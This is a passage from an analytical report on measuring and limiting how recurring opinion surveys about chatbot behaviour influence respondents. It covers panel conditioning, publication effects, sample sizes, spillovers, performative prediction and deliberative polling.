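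These measurements allow a rough check on the lag formula. If the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded steadily over ten months, people lost about a third of the remaining shift every two months, which suggests a w of about 0.32 per wave. The hidden persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted about as long as one wave. If the chatbot argued for a position 50 points from the user's own, k was about 0.02. With u = 0.5 and r = 0.2 as before, AI influence adds only about 0.2 points to a lag of 1.6. If everyone had an openly persuasive conversation in every wave, k would be about 0.18 and AI influence would add about 1.4 points.

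Both estimates are below the 2.5 points in the illustrative example. Both are lowered by the higher w, which means that people return to their own views faster. The weak effect of the hidden persuasion lowers the first estimate further. The estimates combine British and American experiments on different subjects, and k could be higher for behaviour that users see every day.

Changed opinions would plausibly show up in the next survey, the last link in the cycle, because the follow-up questionnaires in these experiments recorded the shifts. But none of the experiments trained a chatbot on survey answers and then retrained it on what its users said later. Researchers have studied the full cycle only in equations and simulations, and the WildChat messages provide only indirect evidence of it.

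## Designing a survey that detects and limits its own influence

A developer can test for reactivity in an ordinary survey wave by including both new and returning respondents and showing only some respondents the earlier results.

### Setting up the experiment

The developer first recruits a fresh sample alongside the returning respondents, using the same recruitment method, questionnaire and dates. Both groups see the same news, so outside events can't easily explain a difference between them. This matters because opinion on AI can change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 12 points to 61 per cent between early spring and summer 2026, a period of protests against their construction.

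Returning respondents may still differ from new ones because some people drop out. The developer can largely avoid this problem by randomising the questions in the first wave, as Halpern-Manners did with an internet panel. Half the recruits answer questions about chatbots voicing opinions, and the rest answer the same number of questions about privacy. In the second wave, everyone answers the chatbot questions. Both halves have taken part once and had similar reasons to leave, so a difference between them probably comes from the earlier chatbot questions. The comparison cannot detect general habits, such as answering in ways that avoid follow-up questions, because both halves have had the same practice.

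Next, a computer randomly selects some returning and some fresh respondents, in separate draws, to see the first wave's average before answering. Everyone else sees an unrelated figure. The average should be the real one. Rothschild and Malhotra showed people random figures and corrected them afterwards, but a developer who did this in a recurring survey could lose respondents' trust. With only one true figure, however, the developer can't measure how the effect changes with the size of the figure.

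The developer also records answers before and after people see the result. However, someone who has just answered 40 may repeat 40 to appear consistent, or guess what the experiment is about. Asking only a random half of each group beforehand shows whether the first answer changes the second. Another option is to ask different questions on the same topic before and after, as in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The developer should then randomise which question comes first, because a difference between the questions could otherwise look like a change of opinion.

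The developer should leave the results of some questions unpublished as controls. Suppose the survey contains 20 similar questions and the developer publishes the results of ten, chosen at random. If answers to those ten shift more by the next wave, publication is the likely cause, since respondents have answered all 20 questions equally often. This comparison also captures the influence of results that people read in the news, but it can miss small effects. If averages typically move by two points between waves for other reasons, the true difference must be about 2.5 points for the developer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Publishing one result may also affect answers to related questions, which would hide part of the effect.

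The developer publicly registers an analysis plan before the wave opens. The plan should state the main question and comparison, how "don't know" answers will be treated, how the analysis will correct for dropout, and the smallest shift that would matter for a decision. If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so a developer who chooses the main question after seeing the results can often find something to report.

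### Reading the four averages

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the average answers in the second wave, after a first-wave average of 60.

| | Did not see the earlier result | Saw the earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh respondents | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Returning respondents | 62 | 64 |

Among people who did not see the result, returning respondents average 1.5 points more than fresh ones. This difference is the conditioning effect, provided that dropout has not made the groups different. The publication effect is the increase from seeing the result, which is one point among fresh respondents and two points among returning ones. The one-point difference between those two increases is the interaction.

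If the developer had surveyed only returning respondents and shown them all the result, the average would have risen four points, from 60 to 64. Half a point of that rise also appears among fresh respondents who were not shown the result. Conditioning accounts for another 1.5 points, publication for one, and the interaction between the two for one. Even the half-point may partly reflect publicity or the adjusted chatbot.

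Dropout makes the 1.5 points less certain than the publication effects, which come from random assignment. Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, show how to calculate the range of conditioning effects that are possible given dropout. They asked members of a Dutch internet panel whether they knew what campylobacter, a bacterium, was. Two years later, 28.1 per cent of returning members and 21.9 per cent of a fresh sample said yes. Because 18.8 per cent of the original members had left, conditioning could have raised the share of returning members who said yes by anywhere from 1.1 to 24.3 points. With further assumptions about the people who left, the estimate was about six points.

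For yes-or-no questions, the range can be no wider than the share who left divided by the share who stayed. Das and colleagues repeated a question about Turkey joining the European Union after a month, when only 2.4 per cent had left, and the range was 2.5 points wide. They found significant conditioning only on knowledge questions, not on attitudes. Short gaps between waves make conditioning easier to measure because fewer people leave, but they may also make it stronger. To limit conditioning, NORC suggests longer gaps or different panellists across waves.

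### How many people the test needs

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d² people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection (the power), and the 2 from the sampling error in both averages. For groups of different sizes, n₁ and n₂, the smallest shift that the test can detect with this power is

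d = 2.8 √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The table applies these formulas to several pairs of groups, including the follow-up to OpenAI's study and the two 2026 waves in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column uses the developer's standard deviation of 25, and no row is adjusted for weighting.

| Groups | Smallest detectable shift, in standard deviations | On the developer's scale |
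|---|---|---|
| 1,570 and 1,570 | 0.10 | 2.5 points |
| Annenberg's two waves: 1,330 and 1,320 | 0.11 | 2.7 points |
| A 1,000-person round split in half | 0.18 | 4.4 points |
| OpenAI's returning and new participants: 685 and 297 | 0.19 | 4.9 points |
| Two of four groups in a 1,000-person round: 250 and 250 | 0.25 | 6.3 points |

A thousand people are therefore too few to reliably detect any of the effects in the invented example. Detecting the 1.5-point conditioning effect would take about 4,400 people per group. An interaction needs four times as many people in total as an equally large difference between two groups, because its estimate combines the sampling errors of four averages. Detecting the one-point interaction would therefore take nearly 80,000 people in total. Most developers should register the interaction as a secondary question and not expect their survey to answer it.

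Recording answers before exposure makes the publication effect easier to detect. If answers before and after exposure correlate at 0.8, using the first answer to predict the second removes 64 per cent of the variance. The developer then needs about 565 people per group to detect a shift of 0.1. Conditioning tests can't use this method because fresh respondents have no earlier answers.

Weighting makes a survey's influence harder to detect. A typical Global Dialogues round has about 1,000 answers, but after weighting they provide only about as much information as 189 unweighted ones. Splitting the round in half would then detect only shifts of about 0.41 standard deviations or more. The unweighted answers can still detect a shift of 0.18 standard deviations among the participants themselves, which is enough to learn whether the survey influences the people who take it.

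Researchers should report a non-significant result with its confidence interval. Even if two groups of 500 have identical averages, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about three points either side of zero.

### Small shifts that add up

A shift of 0.02 standard deviations per wave is half a point on the developer's scale. To detect it in one wave, the developer would need 39,250 people per group. Even by pooling twelve waves, with 500 new people per group in each, the developer could detect only an average effect of about 0.05 standard deviations or more.

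If nothing pulls opinions back, the shifts add up to 0.24 standard deviations, or six points, over twelve waves. With a wave every other month, that takes about two years. If people are anchored to their first opinions and have an openness of 0.8, the total levels off at 0.1 standard deviations, or 2.5 points.

To detect the accumulated effect, the developer should assign each person once, either to a group that sees the results at every wave or to one that never sees them. Both groups should answer the same questions. If people were reassigned at each wave, most would see some of the results, and the two groups' answers would never grow far apart. Detecting a difference of 0.24 at the end takes about 270 people per group. If a tenth of respondents leave after every wave, each group must start with about 870.

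Real trends contain changes as small as this drift. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 52 per cent in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. For a percentage near 50, 0.02 standard deviations is one percentage point. Nobody can tell from such a series alone whether a one-point change came from events, chance or the survey itself.

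### When respondents talk to each other

Randomising individuals works best when one person's answer doesn't depend on what others have seen. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025) explain in *Experimenting with Networks* how conversation violates this assumption. In an invented example based on their linear model, seeing the result raises a person's answer by two points, and everyone also adopts half the average shift among the people they talk to.

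An experiment that compares people who saw a survey result with people who didn't can miss the effect of conversation. Suppose half the public sees the result, and the average answer rises by three points among those people and by one point among everyone else. The experiment finds a difference of two points, which is the direct effect of seeing the result. If everyone saw it, the average would rise by four points, because conversation would add another two as people responded to each other's responses.

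A different error occurs when people pass on the figure itself. If everyone in the comparison group hears it from someone else, the two groups give similar answers and the publication effect seems to be zero. This is unlikely in a random sample of 1,000 people from a large country, since few of them know one another. The risk is greater in a survey of one town, or on a platform where participants read one another's statements. The developer should assign whole sessions instead of individuals in those cases.

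Staggered release by region captures influence that spreads through conversation. The developer randomly chooses half the regions, publishes the first-wave results there, and releases them elsewhere only after the second wave. People who talk to each other mostly live in the same region, so the comparison between regions includes the effect of their conversations. In the example, the measured difference would be the full four points if nobody talked across regional borders, and about 2.9 points if a fifth of each person's conversational influence came from regions in the other group.

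Randomising by region lowers precision because people in the same region tend to have similar opinions. Suppose the developer surveys 50 people in each of 20 regions and 2 per cent of the variance lies between regions. The 1,000 answers then give about as much precision as 505 independent ones, and the smallest detectable shift grows from 0.18 to 0.25. Surveying more regions helps more than surveying more people in each one. With few regions, the two halves can also differ by chance from the start. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) warns of such imbalances and adds that keeping clusters separate makes it hard to measure how far effects spread between people.

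A two-stage design can measure that spread. Researchers first randomly assign communities to different levels of exposure, then randomly choose which individuals in each community are exposed (*Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, 2026; *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, 2026). The developer could send the results to nobody in some towns, to a quarter of residents in others and to three-quarters in the rest. In the example, people who received nothing would move by 0, 0.5 and 1.5 points respectively, entirely because of what others told them. For populations with only a few large clusters, *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020) gives a way to estimate the effect of a small change in the share of people exposed, without knowing who influences whom.

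If the population has no clear boundaries, the developer can release the results to a growing random share of the public. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, prove that researchers can estimate the effect of full release from the averages at each stage, even without knowing the network. In the example, releasing the results to a fifth of the public would raise the average by 0.8 points, and dividing by 0.2 gives the correct full-release effect of four points.

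The division also multiplies every error by five. With fresh samples of 1,000 before and after the release, the four-point estimate would have a standard error of about 5.6. The method assumes that nothing else changes opinion between stages, which is unrealistic over months. Cortez and colleagues note that it generally doesn't cover threshold effects, so it could miss a tipping point. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) suggests that combining gradual release with well-chosen clusters may improve the estimates.

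Staggering by region is more practical for most developers. They would have to release the results through local newspapers or letters, since people in any region can read a website. They should also ask respondents whether they have seen the results, after the main questions. People in comparison regions who say yes should stay in their assigned group, because removing them would leave a less attentive group.

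### What each safeguard costs

A developer can limit reactivity as well as measure it.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Panel conditioning | Repeated recruitment and no record of how individuals change |
| Rotating panels | The build-up of conditioning | Some conditioning remains in every average |
| Delayed publication | Influence on the next wave | The public must wait to check the developer's decisions |
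| Hidden tallies | The influence of early answers on later ones | Participants learn less from one another |
| Randomised statement order | Advantages for statements in favourable positions | Effects of order average out but still add noise |
| Distributions instead of averages | The impression that everyone agrees with the average | Readers may notice the camps and take sides |

Fresh samples are the simplest protection against conditioning, but they measure change less precisely. If the same people's answers correlate at 0.64 between waves, the developer would need about 2,800 new people per wave to measure a change as precisely as with 1,000 returning ones.

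A rotating panel can measure change accurately even when repeated interviews bias its averages. Suppose people stay for four waves, a quarter of the panel is new each time, and every earlier interview adds one point to a person's answer. Once the rotation is fully under way, the average is 1.5 points too high at every wave, but changes between waves are accurate. If everyone is new in the first wave, the survey shows a false rise of 1.5 points over the next three.

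Delaying publication until the next wave has closed protects only that wave. By the third wave, respondents may have read the results of the first. The delay therefore only postpones the publication effect, unless people give less weight to older figures.

Hiding tallies may deprive participants of something they value. In *Dynamic Surveys*, Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues (2025) tested a platform that groups open answers into themes, asks people to rank them and then shows how others ranked them. In two studies with 93 students in total, participants reported giving more thoughtful answers and feeling more involved than in ordinary surveys. Only 44 of them completed the feedback survey, and no comparison group used the platform without seeing others' rankings, so the benefit of that feature is uncertain. Lei and colleagues say the platform isn't meant for studies that need statistical generalisation.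 A developer could keep much of the benefit by showing participants the tallies after their last answer, although participants might remember the tallies in a later wave.

Randomising the order of questions and answers is easy. In its February 2026 survey on AI, Pew Research Center (2026) reversed many answer scales at random, shuffled items within lists and recorded the order in the data file, so analysts can check whether the order affected responses. On a platform such as Polis, randomisation can't fully prevent early statements from influencing participants, because the first participants can only see the statements that already exist.

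Publishing distributions instead of averages has the least certain benefit. In the bounded-confidence models, publishing a distribution can keep camps separate when publishing an average would merge them. In the Norwegian experiment, pie charts reduced the number of neutral answers. No one has tested whether averages or distributions distort opinion less on questions about AI.

### Secrecy and the public's claim to the results

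Never publishing the results is the strongest protection against the publication effect, but respondents and users have a reasonable claim to see them. Respondents gave their time to help decide how a product should behave, and users are affected by the decision. If the results stay secret, nobody outside the company can check whether it followed them or withheld the ones it disliked.

Delaying publication of the results by one wave, and announcing the delay in advance, is easier to defend than keeping them secret permanently. The developer could deposit each wave's results with an independent body on the day the wave closes, so that nobody can alter them before release. Control questions could stay unpublished for longer if the developer lists their topics, sets a release date and doesn't use the answers to change the model in the meantime. If it did use them, the public couldn't examine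 the evidence behind a change that already affects it.

Individual randomisation withholds the result from some respondents only until they have answered, whereas staggered release withholds it from whole regions for two months. That delay may not be justified if the survey has a small audience, because few people could experience the effect being measured.

### Signs that the test or the safeguards are failing

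Several patterns should make a developer suspicious:

- Returning and fresh respondents differ on facts that an interview can't change, such as where they grew up. Dropout has probably made the groups different.
- The people who will see the result already differ clearly from the others before exposure. Either the random assignment has gone wrong or chance has produced unusually different groups.
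- Many people in the comparison group can name the published figure, in which case the experiment will probably understate the publication effect.
- More people leave after seeing the results than after seeing the unrelated figure. Later comparisons are then no longer fully random.
- "Don't know" answers become rarer with each interview while midpoint answers become more common. Respondents may be learning to finish quickly.
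- Differences between people shrink while the average stays still, but only on published questions. People may be moving towards the published average from both sides.

None of these signs proves that the survey is changing opinions, but each gives the developer something specific to check before acting on a trend.

### Reactivity compared with wording

Polls on data centres show how much results can differ within a few months. The table gives the share of American respondents who opposed a data centre near them in 2026. The figures come from Gallup (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*), the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the AI Policy Institute (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*), and a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners, reported by Axios (*New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash*, 2026).

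| Poll | Opposed |
|---|---|
| Gallup | About 70 per cent |
| AI Policy Institute, facility without AI-specific rules | 57 per cent |
| Annenberg, February and March | 49 per cent |
| AI Policy Institute, facility with safety guardrails | 38 per cent |
| Milltown Partners | 34 per cent |

The polls also differed in their dates and samples, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. Some of the organisations have an interest in the subject, such as the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, and Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI companies. But answer options alone could explain the gap between Gallup and Annenberg. In Annenberg's poll, 30 per cent were neutral and 21 per cent were in favour. Among those who took a side, 70 per cent were opposed, which matches Gallup's figure. The 19-point difference within the AI Policy Institute's poll is larger than most wording effects because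 the two versions describe different projects.

General questions about AI show similar gaps. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on random samples. In Pew's survey, 9 per cent said they were more excited than concerned about AI, while 34 per cent told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more good than harm. Pew offered a middle option, which 37 per cent chose. The negative shares were much closer, at 52 and 55 per cent, and all five surveys found more negative than positive views. Wording can therefore change one figure substantially without changing the overall conclusion.

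Explanations within a survey can also affect answers. In Barna's *Here's What Happens When You Explain Artificial Intelligence to U.S. Adults*, the share of respondents who called AI "concerning" fell from 51 to 42 per cent after they read a short explanation. The results include no group that answered twice without the explanation, so repetition may have contributed to the fall. The term used matters too, since 31 per cent strongly agreed that they understood "artificial intelligence", seven percentage points more than for "AI".

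YouGov also warns against questions that give reasons for only one side, and against agree/disagree scales, because some people tend to agree with any statement. The size of such effects can depend on who answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) caution against drawing conclusions about this tendency to agree from low-quality online samples. Their caution also applies to reactivity experiments, where careless answers could hide a real effect.

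Most measured reactivity effects are smaller than these gaps. Large panels showed no detectable conditioning on most questions, and shifts of roughly three to ten points on some others. With a poll weight of 0.14, someone whose answer is ten points from the published average moves 1.4 points toward it. Two reasonable wordings of the assisted-dying question could easily give averages further apart than that.

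However, wording and reactivity affect different conclusions. If the developer asks the same question at every wave, a wording bias mostly cancels out of the change from 60 to 64, but reactivity doesn't, because it develops between waves. Wording is therefore the first concern when the developer is deciding how readily the chatbot should voice opinions, and reactivity is the greater concern when deciding whether the public now wants it to voice them more readily.

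The same wave can test both wordings, because Pew's questionnaire randomly divides respondents between two forms and a developer could put one wording on each. With 500 people per form, the test would have the usual 80 per cent power to detect an average difference of 4.4 points or more between the wordings.

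## Deciding which answers should guide the AI

In the invented results above, the developer's experiment found reactivity. Fresh respondents who had not seen the earlier figure averaged 60.5, and returning respondents who had seen it averaged 64. The developer could follow the first average because the survey had not influenced it, or the second, which reflects what people think after answering twice and learning what others said.

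The third candidate is the fixed point, the figure that would remain true after people had read it. The experiment doesn't measure it directly, because everyone who saw a result saw 60. If answers rise by 0.14 points for each extra point in the published figure, the fixed point for returning respondents is about 64.7.

### A published figure that stays true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because publishing a forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Two papers challenged this argument in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading side or the losing one. Both concluded that a forecast can change the outcome and still come true.

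*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why a published poll figure can still be accurate after people have read it. Let R(p) be the percentage of people who support a proposal after reading that p per cent support it. On a graph of R(p) against p, the curve starts on or above the diagonal R(p) = p, because R(0) can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because R(100) can't be above 100. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so R(p) = p for at least one value of p.

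Suppose 40 per cent of the public want a chatbot to voice opinions on assisted dying when no survey figure has been published. After reading that p per cent want this, 30 + 0.2p per cent do. Publishing the accurate figure, 40, therefore lowers support to 38. The only figure that remains accurate after publication is 37.5, the solution to p = 30 + 0.2p. A developer who didn't know the formula would approach 37.5 by publishing each new survey result in turn, which would be 40, 38, 37.6 and 37.52. This assumes that people react only to the latest figure, and in the same way each time.

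In this example, 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 40, so before publication people answer as if they believed half the public were in favour, and the published figure corrects that guess. This suggests that the best argument for the fixed point is that it shows how people answer when they are right about what others think. The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks other people's opinions should not affect the answer.

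The difference may be too small to matter in practice. Replacing 0.2 with Rothschild and Malhotra's interval of 0.06 to 0.21, while keeping the same starting support and guess, puts the fixed point between 37.3 and 39.4. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points, so a single survey could not reliably distinguish any of these values from 40.

### Jumps, steep reactions and swings

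The proof fails if the reaction has a jump. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which support ends up one point above any published figure up to 50, and one point below any higher figure. Publishing 50 produces 51, and publishing 51 produces 50. No published figure matches the support it produces, because the curve jumps across the diagonal. Something similar could happen in a real public if many supporters relaxed as soon as headlines reported a majority.

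*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics consider smooth reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. A large public might still react fairly smoothly if different people responded to different thresholds. But in markets, smooth individual behaviour may not be enough to guarantee that a correct public prediction exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that there may be no such prediction even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

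Perdomo avoids the problem by choosing at random between publishing 50 and a figure just above it. On average, the published figure and the resulting support are then both about 50. Perdomo also proves that algorithms can find such randomised predictions no matter how people react, provided that outcomes stay within fixed limits. This is little help to a public survey, because in the example every published figure would still be off by a point, and the developer would have chosen it at random.

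A steep reaction can create several fixed points. Suppose support is 20 per cent whenever the published figure is 40 or less and 80 per cent whenever it is 60 or more. Between 40 and 60, support rises three points for each one-point rise in the published figure. The figures 20, 50 and 80 would all remain true after publication. If the first published figure is 49, later results are 47, 41, 23 and 20. If it is 51, they are 53, 59, 77 and 80. Sampling error could therefore determine which of two opposite values the developer attributes to the public.

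A smooth reaction can have several fixed points only if, somewhere on the scale, support rises by at least as much as the published figure does. Reactions this steep seem unlikely, since the poll weights estimated from Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment are all well below one-for-one.

People can also overreact in the opposite direction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula in which a one-sided forecast makes the outcome closer, for instance because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a proposal has 90 per cent support, the formula gives 64 per cent after that figure is published. Publishing 64 raises support to 87, and publishing 87 lowers it to 68. The swings slowly shrink towards a fixed point of about 78 per cent, where publishing the figure no longer changes it.

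In other models the swings never end. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies elections in which every voter responds to the same poll, and finds that voters' individually sensible responses can overshoot and make the results cycle. Several of the cycles depend on everyone reacting at once. A survey with widely publicised results might create that condition, though people have less reason to act strategically in a survey than in an election.

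### Why a stable answer may be a bad one

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem in models whose predictions change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded this field, gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it best fits the data it brings about, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. It proves that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. For a published average judged by squared error, this means that a one-point change in the figure must move answers by less than one point.

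A stable prediction may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively optimal if it has the smallest error after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. One of their examples can be adapted to a survey that asks two groups of users, who lean in opposite directions, whether they want the chatbot to voice opinions. If the developer publishes a prediction of 50 per cent support for the first group, actual support in that group is 70 per cent, and it rises by 0.2 points for every point the prediction is above 50. The second group mirrors the first, so its support is 30 per cent at a prediction of 50 and falls by 0.2 points for every point the prediction is below 50.

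For the first group, 75 is the stable figure. But if the developer measures error by comparing the published figure with each person's yes or no, it gets the smallest error by publishing about 83, even though only 77 per cent then say yes. The exaggerated figure moves the group closer to unanimity, which makes its members easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, in contrast to learning, where a model fits people as they are. A developer who minimised this error would be changing the public's values to make its predictions more accurate.

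Stability has a different weakness, which is that the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable points can end at the prediction with the largest error, once the prediction's influence on outcomes is included. In Perdomo's example, the randomised figure near 50 is right on average but useless for predicting any one person's answer. Publishing 0 or 100 would be wrong about only one person in a hundred, because nearly everyone would follow the figure. Neither kind of accuracy shows that people ended up with values they would endorse.

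Results may also settle without anyone intending it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to stability. This is another reason not to take a close match between a chatbot and its users as a sign that the users approve.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) advises against adjusting election forecasts for voters' expected reactions. The adjustment might make a forecast more accurate, but forecasts should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. The same advice suits value surveys, because a developer who measured 40 and published 37.5 would be reporting a number that no survey had found. Developers can use the fixed point as a warning that support may fall after publication, but it is a poor target for the chatbot.

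### Answers from before the influence

One reason to use uninfluenced answers is that a developer can manufacture public consent, even without meaning to, if it can justify the chatbot's behaviour with answers that it influenced. The developer chooses the questions, decides what to publish and earns money from the chatbot. Answers from new respondents who have seen no results are the hardest for it to influence. They also preserve differences that publication might hide, as it did in the Zurich guessing experiment.

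These respondents have still heard the news, talked to friends and probably used chatbots. PRISM, an international survey about AI models, asked people to describe in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the responses, treats them as "top of mind" preferences rather than deeply considered ones. Recent media coverage and people's familiarity with AI had probably influenced these preferences.

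Even without any published result, what people say they want can differ from what their ratings suggest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said was important to them with their ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who gave an attribute high priority tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture the same attribute. A developer who wants to follow people's own values would still have to choose between their stated priorities and their ratings.

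These replies refute the claim that first answers are free of influence, but the concern about the developer's power remains. Respondents may have absorbed their views from many sources, but it still matters whether the company seeking their approval was one of them. Even a fresh sample cannot rule out the company's influence if respondents already use its chatbot.

### Answers after information and argument

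The chatbot persuasion study used deliberative polling for comparison. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method on the view that opinions deserve more authority when people form them after balanced reading, discussion and expert advice. It seems well suited to unfamiliar questions about AI. If people would change their answer after hearing the main arguments for an hour, their first answer may be a poor guide to what they want.

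*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces this tradition mainly to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that deliberation would let better arguments prevail over power. It also summarises the main objection, that real discussions favour people who already have status, confidence and information. The organisers have power too, since they write the briefing material and choose the experts.

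Another objection is that deliberation makes participants unlike the public they represent, because the chatbot's users will not have read the briefing material. Defenders of deliberation can reply that jurors, too, vote only after hearing evidence that the rest of the public won't hear. The comparison works better for a rule with serious consequences than for a chatbot's tone, where users' immediate reactions are much of what matters.

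Anthis and colleagues measured how far views on AI policy moved in such processes. They asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities before and after each of three procedures. When participants discussed the budget with AI agents, their own allocations changed by 15.4 percentage points on average. When an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, the average change was 13.9 points. No group filled in the budget twice without a procedure in between, so some of this change may be ordinary variation. The 1.5-point difference between the two procedures is better evidence than either change alone that taking part in a discussion changes views.

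### What happened in Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums included people who answered the survey twice without deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two of these online deliberative polls, which randomly assigned people to deliberate or only answer the survey. The 2022 forum, on safety in virtual spaces, had 6,342 people who deliberated and 6,101 who did not, across 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 who deliberated and 1,094 who did not, across four countries.

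Goyal and colleagues looked for changes that don't show up in averages. Suppose three people start at 20, 50 and 80, and after a discussion their answers are 35, 50 and 65. Each may have moved halfway to the average, or the first may have moved from 20 to 65, the second from 50 to 35 and the third from 80 to 50. The average and the spread are the same in both cases, although the second involves much more rethinking.

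To tell such cases apart, Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the share of all pairs of people who keep the same order minus the share who swap places. In the example, τ is 1 if everyone moves halfway to the average and −1/3 if people change places as described. A lower τ means more of what the researchers call opinion mixing.

| Median across questions | Survey only | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
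| τ, 2022 | 0.296 | 0.248 |
| τ, 2023 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| Change in variance, 2022 | −6.8 per cent | −4.0 per cent |
| Change in variance, 2023 | −5.8 per cent | −9.3 per cent |

The deliberation group had a lower τ than the survey-only group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, so the additional mixing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it is small compared with the mixing that happened without deliberation. In 2023, about 31 in 100 pairs of people swapped places in the survey-only group and 34 in the deliberation group. Some of these swaps are artificial, because when two people gave the same answer in only one of the surveys, their order in that survey had to be chosen at random.

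The survey-only groups also provide rare evidence of how people's answers about AI change when they are surveyed twice. In 2023, the variance of their answers rose on only one of 44 questions. The typical fall in variance was 5.8 per cent, which would reduce the developer's standard deviation from 25 to about 24.3. Goyal and colleagues attribute such falls to panel conditioning, and they would also occur if people improvised less the second time. Dropout can't explain the falls, because the calculation uses only people who answered both times. Events between the surveys might explain them, and there was no fresh sample to rule this out.

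Deliberation had less uniform effects. In 2022, disagreement grew on 28 questions and shrank on 43. Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In 2023, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent among people who deliberated, but only from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent in the survey-only group.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the additional mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their positions, but there are other possible explanations. Tired or confused participants would answer more randomly, which also lowers τ. Conformity could lower it too, because people talked in separate small groups. If two people start with the same opinion and one goes along with an enthusiastic group and the other with a sceptical one, they will end up far apart without having weighed any arguments.

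A third event, held in 2021 with 617 participants from American colleges and universities, gives some evidence that reasons mattered. Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. Opinions moved further towards the view a group expressed when its members gave more examples and anecdotes. This was also true of people who had not spoken on the topic. New arguments made no detectable difference, and the study had no survey-only group, so it can't establish that the reasons caused the shifts.

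### Answers that the question creates

On the third view, there is no untouched value for a survey to recover. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) treats forming preferences as part of eliciting them, because people may not know what they prefer until asked. Someone who has never thought about chatbots and assisted dying has no answer ready. A first-time respondent works one out in a few seconds, a returning respondent may build on an earlier attempt, and a participant in a deliberative poll has more material to work with. Since none of these procedures uncovers an existing answer, the developer has to ask which one is fair.

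Taken too far, this view would let a developer pick whichever procedure produced the most convenient answers. It also fits some questions better than others. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter responses, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, while people who asked for longer ones gave it more. These people seem to have had a real preference about length that didn't depend on a single question. Kiley and Vaisey also found evidence of settled opinions on long-debated issues.

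A developer could therefore reasonably use different kinds of answers for different questions. First answers from fresh respondents may be enough for questions about the length or tone of the AI's responses. For an unfamiliar moral question, the developer could commit in advance to collecting and publishing both first and considered answers. If the two sets of answers agree, the developer doesn't need to decide which deserves more authority. If they disagree, the developer could let users choose the AI's behaviour, or make only changes that are easy to reverse.

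Respondents may also want a say in which of their answers counts. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 181 Americans voted on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. About half then explored a display of other people's predicted positions and could listen to those people describe their experiences. In later interviews, several people who had used the display wished they could vote again. One expected to change some answers, but "not dramatically".

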